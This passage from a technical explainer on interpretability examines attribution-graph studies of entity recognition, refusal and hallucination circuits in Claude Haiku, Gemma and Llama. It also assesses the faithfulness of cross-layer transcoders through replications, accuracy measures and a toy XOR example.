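| "Known answer" | +5×: "Chess" 51%, declines 9% | −20×: words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" |
| "Can't answer" | −10×: "Chess" 39% | +20×: declines 54%, "Basketball" 34% |
| "Unknown name" | −20×: "Chess" 88% | +20×: "Basketball" 99% |

The Batkin column fits the graph well. Promoting the "known answer" features weakened both of the other groups, and Haiku named a sport for a man it knew nothing about. Chess came first in all three tests, although Lindsey and colleagues call the choice of sport seemingly random. Chess was also among the top five candidates before any intervention, with a probability of 0.01%. One would expect this if the sports path was already promoting an answer and the "can't answer" features were outweighing it.

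The results in the Jordan column are weaker. Suppressing "known answer" made Haiku hedge, but only at a factor of −20, and the replies weren't ordinary apologies. One was "Playoffs", which looks more like disruption than caution. Haiku still said "Basketball" with "unknown name" promoted at +20×, and the researchers couldn't get it to decline before the intervention broke the model.

That last result contradicts the graph, which has a positive edge from "unknown name" to "can't answer". Lindsey and colleagues say the transcoder may have learned a different mechanism from the model's own here, and that such failures were uncommon in their case studies. They also concede that the high intervention strengths needed throughout suggest they have found only part of the mechanism. Alternatively, the edge may be real but too weak to matter here, since the Jordan features also inhibit "can't answer"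 directly.

### The earlier finding in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2 models four months before the Haiku paper. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They searched for sparse autoencoder features that were active on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, in all four categories. One known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-entity feature responds to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

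Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, yet they changed how the chat model behaved. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

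The Haiku study also describes what activates such features and what they inhibit. But the two studies differ on which features have the stronger effect. In the small Gemma model, the unknown-entity feature alone was enough to cause a refusal, but in Haiku it wasn't. Model size may be part of the reason, since Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

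Attention may also play a part. In Gemma, the unknown-entity feature reduces how much later attention heads attend to the name, which interferes with retrieving facts about the entity. If Haiku's "unknown name" features work partly in this way, the intervention on the Jordan question would have blocked that effect, because constrained patching keeps attention patterns fixed.

### A paper that Karpathy didn't write

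When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not co-author. When asked the same about Josh Batson, an author of the Haiku study, it declined. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson, and promoting them more strongly made Haiku invent more. At +5×, it described him as a researcher with several papers but did not name one. At +15×, it credited him with a made-up paper called "The Batson Principle".

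Several of the "known answer" features were active for the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for the Jordan question. When the researchers suppressed them at −10×, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined to answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe the error as a misfire in which Haiku recognized the name and this suppressed the refusal, even though Haiku didn't know the answer.

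The intervention supports the first half of that explanation. The second half is less certain. In a longer reply that the researchers show, Haiku corrects itself and names a paper that Karpathy did co-author, so it evidently had some of the knowledge and retrieved the wrong title first. Weak "known answer" activity doesn't settle the question either, because these features were also partly active for Batkin, and Haiku declined to answer about him. The researchers leave open whether the circuit tracks what the model knows or only gives a reasonable estimate based on how familiar a name is.

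### Whether declining is the default elsewhere

Not all models refuse by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. It never declined obscure questions about earlier events, though it got two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei found features that mark an upcoming refusal but none that mark an upcoming false answer, and concludes that this model answers by default.

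Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku, declining 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that training after pretraining sets the default. That fits the contrast between Haiku's pickleball guess and its apology, but the comparison with Llama is based on how often Llama declines, not on a traced circuit.

A model can answer even when its activations indicate that a name is unfamiliar. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a simple classifier could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's activations, yet the models tested still wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 7 of 42 famous ones. The circuit in Haiku is one way of connecting recognition of a name to whether the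 model answers.

### Spelling from initials

When Haiku spelled a word from the initials of other words, parallel paths each contributed letters to the output, and the graph showed no point where they joined into an internal representation of the word. But in the 18L graph, the paths join at the "say DAG" features.

The contrast is suggestive, but it compares one prompt in each model. "Say DAG" is also a feature for producing a token, and since the acronym is invented, it has no meaning for 18L to represent. The Haiku finding also rests on a missing feature, which could be missing only because the transcoder never learned it.

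### How the cases were chosen

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough impression of how often a graph was useful, not a measure of how often graphs are correct. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even in these they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They call the examples existence proofs because each is evidence that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt. They make no claim about how common the mechanisms are.

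The method works poorly on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens and on long chains of internal reasoning, because it loses information at each step. It also works poorly on obscure entities, because the transcoder is less likely to have learned features for them and error nodes then dominate the graph. This bias matters for factual recall because the examples, Dallas and Michael Jordan, are very well known. The graphs may be least informative on the obscure facts where models are most likely to make something up.

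Another problem is that a graph shows only active features, so it doesn't normally explain why a model failed to do something, such as decline to answer. The researchers found the inhibition of "can't answer" only by comparing the Jordan question with a nearly identical one about Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues say this generally makes such mechanisms inconvenient to find. Similar circuits could easily go unnoticed if nobody thinks of the right pair of prompts.

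## Measurements of accuracy and independent replications

The published case studies are examples where the method worked, so they can't show how accurate it is in general. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method on ordinary text, mostly with the 18-layer model.

### Matching the original model

The 50% match between 18L and its largest replacement model comes from a test on short random passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. The researchers kept only passages where 18L predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to avoid what they call "boring" tokens. The figure therefore applies only to moderately hard tokens that 18L gets right, and the rate on unfiltered text could well be higher.

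The average reconstruction error, relative to the scale of the MLP outputs, is about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku. Haiku's CLT has three times as many features but nearly twice the error, so the Haiku graphs are based on a rougher approximation than 18L's acronym and basketball graphs.

How much these errors matter depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and prompt tokens rather than error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count more in the average. In the invented "night sky" example, the error node supplied 0.3 of the total input of 3.5 to "say a color", and features and prompt tokens supplied the other 91%.

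A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. If every node on a three-step path gets 80% of its input from sources other than errors, only about half of the influence (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) traces back to the prompt.

18L completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph for this prompt has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders (PLTs), completeness is almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score is only 0.37. PLT paths are longer, which gives errors more chances to enter. The replacement score therefore favors short paths, even when the original model's own path is long.

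Pruning lowers completeness further because the influence of removed nodes then counts as error. For the acronym "IASG" in 18L, the trade-off looks like this:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The default is a sensible compromise for reading, since going from 55 nodes to 236 adds only 0.17. But it leaves 30% of the weighted input unexplained, and the simplified diagrams show even less than the pruned graphs.

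### Predicted and actual effects

A complete graph can still be wrong about how the original model works. To check this, the researchers took 20 prompts, removed features from the original model one at a time and recorded how later features changed. The Spearman correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graphs were fairly good at predicting which features would be affected most. The researchers compared absolute values, so they didn't check whether the graphs had the direction of the effects right. Constrained patching also guarantees some of the agreement.

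A harder test compared how the same change affected activity in 18L and in its local replacement model. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. Larger CLTs reconstruct activity better but did slightly worse on this test, so adding features won't necessarily make the graphs more faithful.

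The case studies could still succeed because their tests were easier to pass. In the Texas swap, for example, the graph only had to predict that "Sacramento" would replace "Austin", not the exact probabilities. The researchers changed whole groups of features, so mistakes about single features could partly cancel out. Constrained patching also leaves fewer layers for errors to build up in, and the researchers usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. A successful swap is good evidence for one strong effect, but it doesn't mean that the graph could predict the result of an arbitrary change.

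### Replications and open tools

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a joint report on replications by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. The replications are only partly independent, since the report's first two authors also led the original papers. Members of Anthropic's fellowship program wrote the circuit-tracer library, EleutherAI wrote a separate library called Attribute, and Goodfire built its own internal version. Circuit-tracer works with both kinds of transcoder and supports Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. People can also draw graphs on the Neuronpedia website without writing code, and had made over 7,000 there by the time of the report.

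The Dallas result replicated in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than Haiku. Its graph contains Texas features leading to "say Austin" features, along with direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Hanna and colleagues repeated the California swap on a slightly reworded prompt, to which Gemma originally answered "Austin" with a probability of 44%. After they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values, "Sacramento" came first at 30%, with "Austin" at 9%. The effect was in the same direction as in Haiku but much smaller, despite stronger interventions.

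Hanna and colleagues also traced a Spanish version of the Jordan prompt, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", in Gemma. The graph has separate features for basketball and for Spanish, and suppressing the Spanish features made Gemma continue in English. This intervention tests how Gemma chooses a language, not how it recalls the sport. Their paper includes the English prompt only as sample code, without results. Neither their paper nor the joint report describes an intervention on the "NDAG" acronym.

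The closest result to the acronym study is in the joint report, where the researchers describe features for spelling properties such as "begins with the letter A". These features appear especially in acronyms and rhymes, and they often fit the task imperfectly. To rhyme with "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for "-ent" itself. The researchers don't know whether the models combine rough rules this way or the transcoder has split one feature into several. The same doubt applies to the separate letter features in 18L.

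*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is more informative because an earlier study had already identified part of the mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. The earlier study had found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, and its replacement model reached 59% token accuracy.

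The graph contains features that promote larger numbers, but many work differently from the neurons. The feature that most influences the answer "18" mainly promotes years above 60, whatever the starting year. Another contributes only when the starting year is 11. A third promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help find a larger number. Goodfire suggests that combining graphs from many prompts might filter out such features. The replication supports the claim that CLTs find relevant features, but not the claim that they recover the known mechanism cleanly.

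The joint report also compares transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs, even with similar numbers of parameters, but PLTs weren't dramatically worse. The researchers also fine-tuned one set of GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's output probabilities better. This reduced the mismatch from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching the output better doesn't guarantee a more complete graph.

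### How a CLT can skip a step

A group of researchers who used both kinds of transcoder noticed that findings from PLT graphs often didn't appear in CLT graphs. To see how this could happen, they built a toy network whose workings they knew. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false.

The first layer has four neurons:

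$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1) \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1) \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If a is true and b is false, e is 1. In the opposite case f is 1, and if a and b are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer then combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The sum of the four neurons is 2 only if both XORs are true, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The network therefore needs two steps, and cutting the connection between the layers prevents it from computing the answer.

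The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, it used only eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each recognized one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. A graph from this CLT would show the inputs leading straight to i. A PLT trained on the same network kept the second step because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

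This is possible because a single layer can also solve the problem with a lookup table. For instance, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 only when a and c are true and b and d are false. Three similar units cover the other cases.

The training loss favors the shortcut because its sparsity penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes to two layers with decoder vectors of length 1, that length is √2, or about 1.4. Two separate features, one for each layer, would have a combined length of 2. Writing to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another feature there, and the tanh in the penalty reduces the added amount further.

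### Evidence from real models

The same researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the top output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in PLT graphs it built up steadily through the model. Both results fit the theory, but they would also appear if the CLT were only merging repeated copies of the same feature, as Anthropic designed it to do.

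Gemma has memorized the MIT software license. At the point where the next word is "sell", the PLT graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license. The CLT graph had no such features and made the answer look like pure memorization. The researchers say they don't know which graph is right, but the effect on the made-up license suggests that Gemma uses something more general than a memorized phrase.

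One reader of the study objected that a single layer can solve the toy problem, so it may not matter which circuit the CLT shows. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the problem, and that model used two steps. They also responded to the suggestion that the license example shows only one missed feature. They said the loss encourages CLTs to miss features in middle layers, but agreed that they needed more examples.

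Another reader wanted to see the CLT fail on inputs other than 1 and −1, since unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new cases. The lookup table above does fail in this way. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, it outputs 0, while the original network outputs 1. The researchers thought such tests were worth trying, but pointed out that two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input. However, a difference that never affects any prediction would matter much less to most users of these graphs.

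The researchers had proposed penalizing each decoder vector separately. A reader who had tried this on Qwen-3 replied that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers, so the penalty may not be the main cause of the imbalance.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides some further evidence from two open CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the cross-layer connections may be unfaithful, but call the finding preliminary. However, a feature that correctly summarized work spread over several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

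### What this means for the recall graphs

Ameisen and colleagues had already raised the risk of skipped steps with their Copenhagen example. For the recall graphs, a bias towards short paths should weaken claims that a step is absent more than claims that one is present. This is an inference from the toy model, and researchers have not measured it in 18L or Haiku. The Texas features appeared in Haiku's graph despite any such bias, and the swaps give separate evidence for them. The direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" is more doubtful. A Dallas feature's decoder vectors stand in for the outputs of later MLPs, so an apparent memorized shortcut could include work that Haiku does in several steps. The direct edges from Jordan's name to "basketball" in 18L have the same problem.

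### One prompt at a time

Even a perfectly faithful graph describes only one prompt. The joint report calls attribution graphs "execution traces", or records of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing its general method for addition. Similarly, the Dallas graph shows Haiku using the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, but not how Haiku stores capitals in general.

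Combining prompts won't necessarily fix this if the transcoder has lost the general pattern. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show many lookup-table features for particular combinations of numbers. According to the joint report, transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures because training doesn't reward preserving them.

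### Circuits built from neurons

If transcoders introduce these problems, one alternative is to use the model's own neurons instead. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder, but they chose which neurons to keep by how active they were. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this wasn't a fair test, because Anthropic never reported what happens when neurons replace CLT features in its tracing method.

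Researchers traced neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with a similar attribution method. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the researchers set the other neurons to their average values. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

On the Dallas question, tracing the chat version of Llama identified 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups as in the Haiku study, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name other states' capitals. Changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer, just as in Haiku. The experiment didn't use transcoders, so it is the best evidence that the Texas step isn't an artifact of them, although the researchers selected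 the neurons by hand and may have grouped them to fit the result they expected.

Arora and colleagues also adjusted one "say a capital" neuron on a set of 50 similar questions, and in most cases could make Llama answer with the state instead of its capital. This shows that one part of the circuit plays the same role across many of these facts, though it doesn't explain how Llama stores them.

Other researchers have started using neuron attribution to narrow down candidates before running interventions. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), all 18 neurons in the final circuit for the open model Pythia-1b ranked in the top 35 by attribution.

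Neurons and transcoder features overlap more than the usual account of polysemantic neurons suggests. Across 13 open PLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features closely matching a single neuron made up around half of the feature activity in later layers. The other features were less stable. When the researchers trained a million-feature transcoder twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features reappeared, and roughly half of those matched neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron-like features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

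Transcoders still did much better than neurons at recognizing two-word phrases. Their best feature for a phrase was most active on that phrase in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. In the basketball prompt, one of 18L's features responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", whereas a graph built from neurons might have no single unit for his name.
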